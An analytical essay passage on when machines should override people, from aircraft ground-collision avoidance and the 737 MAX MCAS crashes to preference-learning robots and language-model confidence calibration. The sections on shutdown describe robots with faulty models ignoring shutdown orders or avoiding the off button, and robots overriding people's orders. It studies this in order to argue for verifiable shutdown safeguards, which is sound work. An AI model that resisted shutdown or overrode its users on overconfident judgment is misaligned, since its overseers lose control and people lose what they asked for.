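Counting saves takes some judgment, because a save is a crash that didn't happen. For another fighter, the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The totals also leave out needless takeovers, so they show that the system saves lives but not how often its takeovers are necessary.

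### A version for small aircraft

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They tested a NASA system tuned for the Cessna 172, a common four-seat training aircraft.

To measure protection, they simulated 64,493 flights over a region of southern California that is flat in the north and mountainous in the south. Each flight began with a random position, speed, bank angle and wind. One autopilot steered the aircraft towards the ground until the system handed control to a second autopilot for the recovery. The system took control 49,804 times, and the aircraft hit the ground in 771 of those cases, a protection rate of 98.45%. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains at speeds so low that the aircraft could barely climb.

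To measure nuisance, they used position data that Cessna 172s had broadcast around Van Nuys airport, near Los Angeles, from January to April 2021. They reconstructed each aircraft's movements and ran the system on them to find when it would have taken over. The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. The system would have taken over at least once in 34% of the segments and 6,757 times in total, or twice per flight hour. That rate is 20 times the highest that LeClair and colleagues would allow anywhere.

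Those figures are somewhat too high. Speeds and bank angles were estimates, under 1% of the segments contained false altitude readings, and a few takeovers were reasonable responses to pilots practising emergency landings away from any runway. LeClair and colleagues also report few nuisance activations in 61 hours of test flights with another version of the NASA software, including flights near airports. But lowering the rate by a few percent would still leave it far above the proposed limits.

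Most of the needless takeovers happened close to runways, because a landing aircraft descends to the ground, which is what the system is designed to prevent. The system has a list of runways and ignores threats inside a rectangle around each one. In the March data, this cut the number of takeovers from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of segments without a takeover from 40% to 66%. Most of the remaining takeovers occurred just outside a rectangle, often as a pilot practising repeated landings lined up with the runway. Errors in the position data also sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on it.

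The system checks whether a predicted path enters a buffer, without calculating the probability of a crash. Over a mountain ridge at night, a path into the buffer probably means that the pilot hasn't seen the ridge, but on the approach to a runway, it almost always means that the pilot is landing. A fixed physical trigger therefore amounts to a high confidence threshold over the ridge and a very low one near the runway. If the system ignores threats near runways, the threshold there rises to 100%, which also removes the protection.

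The 98.45% figure is the chance that a takeover succeeds when the aircraft is heading for the ground, so it has no bearing on a confidence threshold, which concerns the chance that the aircraft is in danger when the system takes over. A rough calculation shows how much the two can differ. LeClair and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private and training flights, at 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that systems like this could prevent up to 26% of them, or at most one in about 390,000 flight hours. A system that took over twice an hour would do so about 780,000 times in that period, and a single fatal crash caused by a takeover would cancel the benefit. Hook and colleagues warn that a takeover during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft.

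Van Nuys has many training flights, so the national ratio is probably less extreme. But even at the proposed cruise limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours, the system would have about 390 nuisance activations for each fatal accident it prevented. A system that is wrong almost every time it acts can still be worth having if its mistakes are nearly harmless.

Some of the nuisance comes from cautious choices. The terrain map is designed to err high, by about 15 feet in the area tested, and in earlier tests the predicted recovery paths ran below the ones the aircraft flew. Both errors make a crash look closer than it is. Most of the simulated recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, so the system could have waited longer before taking control. Engineers usually call such errors conservative because they reduce the risk of missing a danger, but they also make the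 system override the pilot more readily. Hook and colleagues conclude that the designers might give up some protection to reduce nuisance.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Mistakes by an automatic system can be fatal, as they were with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle became too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Two aircraft crashed after false readings activated MCAS: Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

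MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the sensor in use had been miscalibrated and read about 21 degrees too high. Ethiopian investigators found that the left sensor on the Ethiopian flight read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. A higher activation threshold would not have stopped MCAS from activating on that flight, since 74.5 degrees is far above any threshold a designer might choose.

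MCAS could also activate repeatedly. When a pilot moved the stabilizer back with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the reading was still high, pushed the nose down again. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up, they gave new evidence that they wanted the opposite, but the software did not use it.

Each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, and repeated activations could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column. They could still cut off the electric trim, as a different crew had done on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight before landing safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut it off, but then couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air at high speed. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions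 about how crews would respond were wrong, and that the manuals and training had not prepared pilots for MCAS.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had made three main changes to MCAS:

| Original design | Revised design | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Used one sensor | Compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Cross-checks the evidence |
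| Could activate again while the reading stayed high | Activates once, and again only after the angle has returned to normal | Limits repetition |
| Could move the stabilizer further than the control column could counter | Always leaves the pilot able to control the nose with the column alone | Limits authority |

The cross-check makes MCAS much less likely to activate falsely. Suppose each sensor fails high on one flight in 100,000. With one sensor, MCAS would activate falsely that often. With two, both would have to fail on the same flight, which would happen once in 10 billion flights if the failures were independent. They may not be, since ice can affect both sensors. MCAS would also be unavailable on about one flight in 50,000, whenever either sensor had failed, because, like Auto GCAS, it does nothing when the evidence is doubtful.

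The limits on repetition and authority work even if both sensors are wrong, because they are deviation limits and apply however confident the machine is. LeClair and colleagues want a similar limit in Auto GCAS for small aircraft. It would send its commands through the aircraft's ordinary autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates.

They also conclude from the FAA's review of the 737 MAX that a safety system should be judged by the accidents it may cause on otherwise safe flights, as well as by those it prevents. This applies to their own proposed limits. One dangerous malfunction per 100,000 hours in cruise would mean about four for every fatal accident the system could prevent. For the system to prevent more accidents than it causes, pilots would have to counter roughly three of those four malfunctions. Boeing also assumed that pilots would counter a malfunction, and that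 assumption proved wrong.

### Physical danger and what the pilot wants

These systems have a much easier task than a robot that has to work out what a person wants. Auto GCAS doesn't need to learn the pilot's preferences from past orders, because almost no pilot wants to crash. It has to estimate speed, position, terrain and whether the pilot is about to react, and engineers can check most of those estimates against measurements. Hook and colleagues could compare the stored map with a more detailed one, and could count crashes in simulation because it is clear whether an aircraft has hit the ground. Even 64,493 simulations could not show whether a traveller would have preferred a later flight, because the simulated traveller would have whatever preferences the programmer gave her.

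The record of Auto GCAS therefore supports setting a high threshold for overrides and not acting when in doubt, where a machine can measure the danger directly. It is much weaker evidence about overrides that depend on guessing a person's preferences. Even Auto GCAS has to make one such guess, about whether a pilot descending towards the ground means to land. It relies entirely on the runway rectangles to judge this, and most of its needless takeovers happened where they led it to judge wrongly.

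## How a wrong model of the person turns overrides into losses

A robot that carries out a traveller's orders has far more to guess about what she wants than Auto GCAS has to guess about a pilot, and its model of her can be wrong in at least four ways:

1. The noise level is wrong. The robot thinks she makes more mistakes, or fewer, than she really does.
2. A feature is missing. She cares which airport she flies from, but the model covers only price and departure time.
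3. The model contains irrelevant features. It allows for her caring about the colour of the aircraft, and she doesn't.
4. The list of options is wrong. The robot thinks she turned down the later flight, but she never saw it.

A wrong noise level changes how far each order moves the robot's posterior. A missing feature makes the posterior settle on the wrong weights, or makes sensible orders look like mistakes. Irrelevant features spread the posterior over more possibilities, so it narrows more slowly. A wrong list of options can move the posterior away from the truth.

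### A wrong noise level

Milli and colleagues proved that assuming the wrong noise level does not change which action a maximum-likelihood robot chooses. Such a robot adopts the weights that make the past orders most probable. In their model, the probability of an order depends on the weights $\theta$ and the noise level $\beta$ only through the ratio $\theta/\beta$, so a robot that assumes twice the true noise level arrives at weights twice as large. This doubles every action's score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the robot chooses the same action.

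The optimal Bayesian robot lacks this protection, because its prior includes assumptions about how large the weights are. The higher the noise level it assumes, the more it relies on the prior rather than the orders. In the earlier flight example, assuming a noise level of 0.5 instead of 2 cut the robot's confidence in the later flight from 77% to 14%, so it obeyed instead of overriding.

In that example, overestimating how careful the traveller was made the robot too obedient. The same mistake can also make it too ready to override her. Suppose the robot knows that one of two flights is better for her by 2 units, but starts with no opinion about which. She has ordered the later one twice and now orders the early one, which leaves the robot with one order's worth of net evidence for the later flight. It would be 73% confident in the later flight if it assumed a noise level of 2, and 98% confident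 if it assumed 0.5. If her true noise level is 2, a robot that assumes 0.5 passes a 95% threshold for overriding her when it should be only 73% confident.

Both robots still have the same favourite, as we would expect from the theorem for maximum likelihood. But to apply a confidence threshold, a robot must also compute the probability of its favourite, which depends on the noise level. So adding a threshold can make a robot that was immune to this error vulnerable to it.

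Language models seem to make the error in a consistent direction. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. Those models are old by now, but an assistant with the same bias would infer too much from each order.

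In Milli and colleagues' setting, the damage fades with time. After enough orders, the Bayesian robot also settles on the right ranking, as long as its prior doesn't rule out the rescaled weights. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the standard noise model also tolerates any error in the noise level when actions have later consequences, but not even a tiny error about how much the person discounts the future or how the world responds to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a robot that assumes people never err can tolerate essentially no error in its model of them.

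### Missing and extra features

In 2017, Milli and colleagues also simulated maximum-likelihood robots with too many or too few features. Robots with extra features obeyed more than a robot with the correct list, but their advantage over blind obedience stayed positive and rose to the maximum. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their advantage could turn negative, an outcome Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret".

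By a rough calculation, with all ten features, the best of ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average, and the person's own orders are worth a little over 3. A robot that sees only eight of the features can eventually earn about 4.2, well above what her orders earn. With four features it can earn at most about 2.9, and with two about 1.9. More orders don't raise these limits, so the robot with two features would lose more than 1 per step, compared with obeying, for as long as it kept overriding.

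The losses are worse than the robot's general ignorance would suggest, because the robot overrides exactly when the person orders something it didn't expect. Suppose the robot knows perfectly how the traveller weighs price and time, and on those features the later flight is better by 2. On one trip in ten, though, she has a reason to fly early that its model can't represent, which makes the early flight better by 4. The robot is certain that every order for the early flight is a mistake.

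| Her noise level | Share of early-flight orders where she had the hidden reason | Average result of overriding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 86% | −3.2 |

A careful person rarely orders the early flight by mistake, so when she does order it, she probably has the hidden reason. A careless person orders it by mistake more often than for that reason, so overriding still helps on average. The robot expects to gain 2 from overriding either person.

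When the missing feature is correlated with one the robot can see, the robot also learns something false. If the later flights usually leave from the airport near her home, the robot may conclude that she likes to fly late, and become more confident with each order that fits the pattern. When she then orders an early flight from the same airport, it may book her a late one from the far side of the city.

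There are some orders such a robot will never carry out. It always takes the action that is best under its estimate of the weights, so if no weights in its model make the ordered action best, no amount of evidence will lead it to obey. Milli and colleagues prove this for any robot of this type, and it explains why a robot whose model has too few features disobeys so much. With a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so given ten different actions, the robot will always refuse eight. With nine or more features that vary independently, any of the ten could be best, so the robot could obey any order.

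Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. With more features, the robot has more weights to learn and its advantage takes longer to appear. A long list also helps only if it contains the feature that matters. If the choice of airport matters, for example, a hundred details about the aircraft don't help a robot that has no feature for the airport.

### A wrong list of options

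An order is evidence of a person's preferences only among the options she knew about. If the traveller never saw the later flight, her order for the early one isn't evidence that she prefers it, and the robot should stay 90% confident that she prefers the later one. A robot that thinks she compared the two will lower its confidence to 77%, or to 14% if it also thinks she is careful. On her next trip, it may override an order for a late flight because it inferred a preference for early flights that she never expressed.

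*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she overlooked a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The experiments measured the effect in simulated grids containing lava, where the robot had to learn how much a person minded lava and long routes. The simulated person demonstrated the best route on her own list of possible routes, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different list. The loss was how much worse the robot then did than it would have with the right list.

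The median loss was zero in every category of error, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its route. The average loss was 0.23 when the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's, and the robot's list included everything on hers. When her list also contained routes missing from the robot's, the average was 2.06, and the largest single loss was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person picked the least bad of several poor routes, which was also the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that she preferred long routes through lava.

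Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot assume the person chose from a long list of options, since that makes the worst case less likely. But this doesn't prevent the peanut error, which comes from assuming that the shopper considered more options than she did. They also found that some errors cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the robot is equally likely to mistake each list for the other, the expected loss is zero.

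### Whether a small error stays small

No model of a person is exactly right, so a lot depends on whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the error in the inferred preferences can be large. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model but whose true weights are very far from those the robot infers. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model only at the exact actions the robot observed.

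Under a further condition, they proved a reassuring bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the true weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the gap between what the person does, $\pi^*$, and what the model predicts, $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations she meets. Halving the gap halves the bound. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that a person who already prefers an option never switches to another because the first becomes more valuable. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds.

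Their experiments agreed with the bound. In one, ten people played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The closer the robot's model came to how they played, the more accurately the robot inferred where they were trying to land. But the robot had only one unknown number to infer. Both the experiment and the bound also assume that the robot has the right list of features, so they are evidence about errors in modelling behaviour and don't address the problem of missing features.

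*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that inference suffered badly when a robot treated systematic mistakes, such as short-sightedness, as random noise. Getting the type of mistake right was often enough to improve inference greatly, even if the robot had the mistake's strength wrong.

More recently, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested models of people in a larger problem. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without telling it what the house should look like. The most useful model of the human player combined imitation of people with a search through possible moves. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, and more of the house got finished. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too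 high and a player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. So an imperfect model of people can be good enough, at least when the assistant can represent any goal the player might have, which here is always some arrangement of blocks.

A model that predicts people better isn't always the better one to learn from. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared robots that assume a person is just pursuing her goal with robots that assume she is also trying to teach them. They proved that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming she isn't. In data from 60 participants, the robot that didn't assume people were teaching did better even with those who were trying to teach. Estimating how much each person was teaching didn't help. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies the same distinction to robots trained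 in simulation, comparing how realistically a model behaves with how well robots trained on it perform.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for assuming that the person is teaching the robot what she wants. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a half-built shape. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, so a person who places her block at the side might be building either. Suppose the robot doesn't assume that she chooses her block as a signal. If it began more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, it will still favour that shape after she places her block at the side, so it completes the second shape whatever she does. If the robot does assume that she is signalling, it interprets a block at the side as a request for the first shape, and she can always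 get what she wants.

That gives her more control, but only if she has learned the code. Suppose the robot starts 80% sure of the second shape, its prior is accurate, and she isn't signalling. The stubborn robot builds the right shape 80% of the time. The robot that looks for signals does so only 60% of the time, because half the people who want the second shape start at the side anyway.

### What a higher threshold can repair

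The earlier calculation, in which a confidence threshold of $t$ earned $t(1-t)$ per order, assumed that the robot's probabilities were accurate. Keep the equal stakes and the even spread of stated confidence $p$, but suppose the robot is overconfident by a fixed amount $b$, so that when it states $p$, the override is better only $p-b$ of the time. The payoff becomes

$$\int_t^1\big(2(p-b)-1\big)\,dp=(1-t)(t-2b)$$

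and the best threshold rises from 0.5 to $0.5+b$. The table compares an accurate robot with one that is overconfident by 0.3 and with one whose confidence carries no information, because its overrides are right 40% of the time whatever it states.

| Threshold | Accurate | Overconfident by 0.3 | Right 40% of the time at any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.08 |
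| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 turns the overconfident robot's loss into a gain. That gain is only about a sixth of what an accurate robot could achieve, because the overconfident robot is right only 70% of the time even when it is completely certain. The robot whose confidence carries no information makes a loss at every threshold below 1, and raising the threshold reduces the loss only by permitting fewer overrides.

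The best threshold depends on $b$, but the designer needs only an average value of $b$ to choose it. The payoff falls in a straight line as $b$ rises, so if she thinks $b$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, she should set the threshold as if $b$ were 0.2.

If $b$ is 0.5 or more, no threshold makes overriding worthwhile. Gaps that large occur in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), where software agents estimated whether they had completed a task. The worst, a Gemini model, predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best calibration, though they remained overconfident. These agents were judging their own work rather than a person's wishes, and the average gap may not hold at every level of confidence. Still, an agent's claim to be 95% confident would be weak evidence for a designer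 to rely on.

A threshold can therefore repair exaggerated confidence, provided that the overrides the robot is surest of are right often enough to be worthwhile. A wrong noise level can produce this kind of error. In the example with three orders, the robot stated 98% confidence when 73% was correct, but more evidence would still have made it more likely to be right. A missing feature can cause errors that a threshold can't repair. The robot that didn't know the traveller's reason for flying early was certain every time, so its overrides would have cleared any threshold and still led to losses.

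### When the order is to stop

An order to shut down is the most serious one to get wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey gives examples in which a robot with a faulty model ignores this order. In one, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the gains in all the other cases can offset.

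A shutdown order doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

Hard-coding also fails if the robot can avoid situations where it can be ordered to shut down. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down and achieves nothing. The robot will avoid the button for even the slightest benefit if the reward exactly matches what it expects to lose by shutting down.

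This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' guarantee for the optimal robot, because the guarantee requires a correct posterior. A robot with the wrong reward function never reaches a correct posterior, however many orders it sees. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, so that shutdown works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

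*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later supports the same conclusion. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy five standard requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. It proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that the robot treats those protecting shutdown as hard limits before it considers its task.

The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives a more hopeful account of some failures. In its examples, a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants, and knows she sometimes orders a shutdown by mistake, may refuse to shut down. But it typically waits or gathers more information, and is unlikely to go ahead with the plan she rejected. The robot is cautious because it is uncertain, whereas Carey's faulty robot has no uncertainty about the part of its model that is wrong.

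In another of Carey's examples, a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action, and the robot always carries it out as the bad one. This error is harder to notice because the robot predicts every order perfectly and would pass a test of those predictions.

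## Whether a robot can tell that its confidence is misplaced

The robot that treats two actions as one is a counterexample to a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed. Under their safeguard, a robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model can account for those orders. It starts to override orders only if the model can.

### A trial period of obedience

The check relies on how a maximum-likelihood robot treats the first order it receives. The robot has no prior and no other evidence yet, so its estimate depends only on that order. If any weights in its model make the ordered action best, multiplying them by a large number makes the order almost certain, so the robot chooses weights under which the order was right and obeys. The designer has to cap the size of the weights, because otherwise larger ones always fit better. The robot disobeys a first order only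 if no weights in its model make that action best.

During a trial of $B$ orders, the robot takes each order in turn and fits weights to that order alone, as if it were the first. It then checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. With $\tilde{\mathcal O}_1$ for the share of orders that pass and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance, the rule is

$$a_n=\begin{cases}o_n & \text{if } n\le B\\ o_n & \text{if } n>B \text{ and } \tilde{\mathcal O}_1<1-\epsilon\\ \arg\max_a\,\phi(s_n,a)^{\top}\hat\theta_n & \text{if } n>B \text{ and } \tilde{\mathcal O}_1>1-\epsilon\end{cases}$$

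A low share means that the person often gives orders that no weights can explain. The model is then probably missing a feature, so the robot stays obedient permanently. Milli and colleagues simulated this rule with a trial of ten orders. Robots with missing features earned more reward with the rule than without it, and robots with the full list of features did equally well either way.

The test would not work for the optimal Bayesian robot, because its prior may lead it to disagree with a first order. In the flight example, the robot that began 90% sure of the later flight still favoured it after an order for the early one, even though nothing was wrong with its model. Milli and colleagues count this as another reason to prefer maximum likelihood, besides the fact that a wrong noise level does not affect it.

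Even with the right estimator, the test is weak, because each order only has to make sense by itself. A traveller who orders the cheapest flight on Monday and the dearest on Tuesday passes, with different weights each day. In a setting like that of the simulations, with ten actions whose features vary independently, the number of actions that could be best under some weights rises quickly with the number of features:

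| Features in the robot's model | Actions out of ten that some weights make best, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 9.5 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

A robot with four features would therefore agree with about 95% of orders even if the person chose them at random, and it would agree with all ten trial orders about 60% of the time. But by the earlier estimate, a robot that sees only four of the ten relevant features already does slightly worse than one that follows the person's orders, so the test reliably detects only models that are much too small.

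It also misses other kinds of errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that if the robot confuses two actions and the better one is shutting down, it will pass its trial and then ignore every order to shut down.

Milli and colleagues describe a more general scheme called policy mixing. At step $n$ the robot obeys with probability $c_n$ and otherwise follows its own estimate, and $c_n$ declines towards zero. A trial period without a test is the special case in which $c_n$ is 1 for the first $B$ steps and 0 afterwards. Obeying gives the robot no advantage over blind obedience, so its advantage under mixing is $(1-c_n)\Delta_n$. With $c_n=1/n$ and a constant advantage per step, the robot gives up about seven and a half steps' benefit over the first thousand. The loss is small because the robot learns from orders whether or not it obeys them. But if the model is wrong and $\Delta_n$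 is negative, mixing only postpones the losses, since $c_n$ declines regardless of the evidence in the orders.

### When no preference explains a correction

A robot can judge each input from the person as it arrives, instead of giving its model a single pass or fail. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) worked with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns when people push it. In their example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's model includes the distance to the table but not the distance to people. Her push also changes the arm's height, so an ordinary learning robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

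Their remedy is to infer the noise level together with the weights:

$$P(\theta,\beta\mid u)\;\propto\;P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\,P(\theta,\beta)$$

Here $u$ is the person's input. (Bobu and colleagues use $\beta$ the opposite way, so a high value in their papers means little noise.) If some weights explain the input well, a low noise level fits best and the robot learns a lot. If none do, the input looks noisy under all of them and is weak evidence about the weights, so the robot's estimate changes little. Bobu and colleagues call this measure of fit situational confidence. Measuring it requires fixing the overall size of the weights, because the robot can infer only the ratio of the weights to the noise level from a person's input.

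For pushes, the robot needs an answer almost at once, so it uses a shortcut. It compares the push with the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{2\lambda}{k}\Big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\Big)$$

The constant $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ sets how much people mind the effort. Someone who wanted the arm lower could have pressed down gently, so a hard sideways push that happens to lower it produces a high noise estimate. The robot has learned how likely each noise estimate is when a known feature explains the push, from training on pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It uses this to work out the probability that a known feature explains a new push, and learns more from the push when that probability is higher.

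*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later extended the method to complete demonstrations. The researchers asked 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

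| What people tried to do | In the model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with little noise, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | High noise under all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident but false wish to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

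The last two rows show opposite failures. From the new starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit well but was wrong. For the table, the mathematically best path lowers the cup to the tabletop immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so they looked careless to the robot even though it had the right feature.

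The researchers tested corrections on two more groups of 12. In the first, each person gave the arm one push, and the estimated noise was significantly lower when the robot's model contained the feature the person was correcting. The second group taught the arm to stop carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the model lacked the relevant feature, a robot that estimated the noise ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one that assumed a fixed noise level ($p=0.001$). When the model had the feature, the two did not detectably differ. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated the noise, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at the task or at understanding them. The method stops the robot from learning a false lesson, but a robot that has no feature for the cup's angle still won't learn to keep the cup upright.

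A robot that can't explain a correction still has to choose how to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it might stop and ask, or might dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction amounts to overriding the person when the robot understands them least. For a robot that takes orders, it would be safer to carry out the order without learning anything from it.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge two basic limits. The robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its model is rich enough to fit almost any single input with some choice of weights. And when the model fits badly, the robot can't tell whether the error is in its list of features or in its assumptions about how people err.

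The careful traveller from the earlier example shows how serious the first limit is. Her noise level is 0.5. The later flight looks better by 2, but on one trip in ten a hidden reason worth 6 favours the early one, so she orders the early flight on about 12% of trips. A traveller with no hidden reasons and a noise level of 1 orders it about as often. A robot that infers the noise level will settle on about 1 for both travellers and override both when they order the early flight. Each override leaves the first traveller worse off by 3.2 on average and the second better off by 2.

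More varied trips would distinguish the two travellers, as Bobu and colleagues suggest when they call for diverse data. If the visible gap between the flights were 4, the traveller with hidden reasons would still order the early flight about 10% of the time, and the other about 2%. The robot could then detect that its model was failing with the first traveller. The second limit would still apply, because someone who taps the wrong button on one trip in ten, whatever the stakes, would leave almost the same record, and the robot would be right to override this third traveller.

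### Stated confidence in unfamiliar conditions

An assistant built on a language model may have no explicit posterior to check. A designer can instead ask it to state its confidence in each answer, then measure calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence is useless for telling them apart. A model can have a low calibration error and still have a poor AUROC. As Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*, a model that always states its average accuracy looks well calibrated, but its stated confidence is no help in finding which answers are wrong.

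AUROC matters more for a confidence threshold, because a higher threshold can correct for exaggerated confidence but not for confidence that carries no information.

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate, though part of the improvement disappears on new tasks. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer questions that require combining several facts and to state a confidence $q$ in each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that score. A model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. They then tested the model on six other datasets.

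| Model | Calibration error, training task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, training task | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Trained only to be right | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained also on confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The last model's calibration error rose sevenfold on other tasks, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. If the whole error of 0.21 were overconfidence, the model would be right about 69% of the time when its confidence was 90%. With equal stakes, a designer who knew this could correct for it by raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.71.

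Other recent work finds a similar pattern. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which moved from maths to factual questions, one method measured a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. The method had an AUROC of 0.74 but a calibration error of 0.32. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a model tuned on people's preferences was overconfident under changed conditions mainly when its confidence was medium or high, the levels at which overrides happen. A standard correction, which rescales all the model's probabilities in the same way, only partly fixed this.

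Better training narrows the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Finlay and colleagues used maths problems to train models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the lowest calibration error on two of three outside datasets. But *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate programs trained to judge a model's answers didn't reliably keep their gains on code and factual questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its method's formal guarantee doesn't hold when the test questions differ from those used for calibration, although the method still did better than the model's own token probabilities.

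*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports the worst case for a threshold. AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, on biomedical questions far harder than those used for tuning. According to the paper, existing corrections can't repair this because they assume confidence still carries some information.

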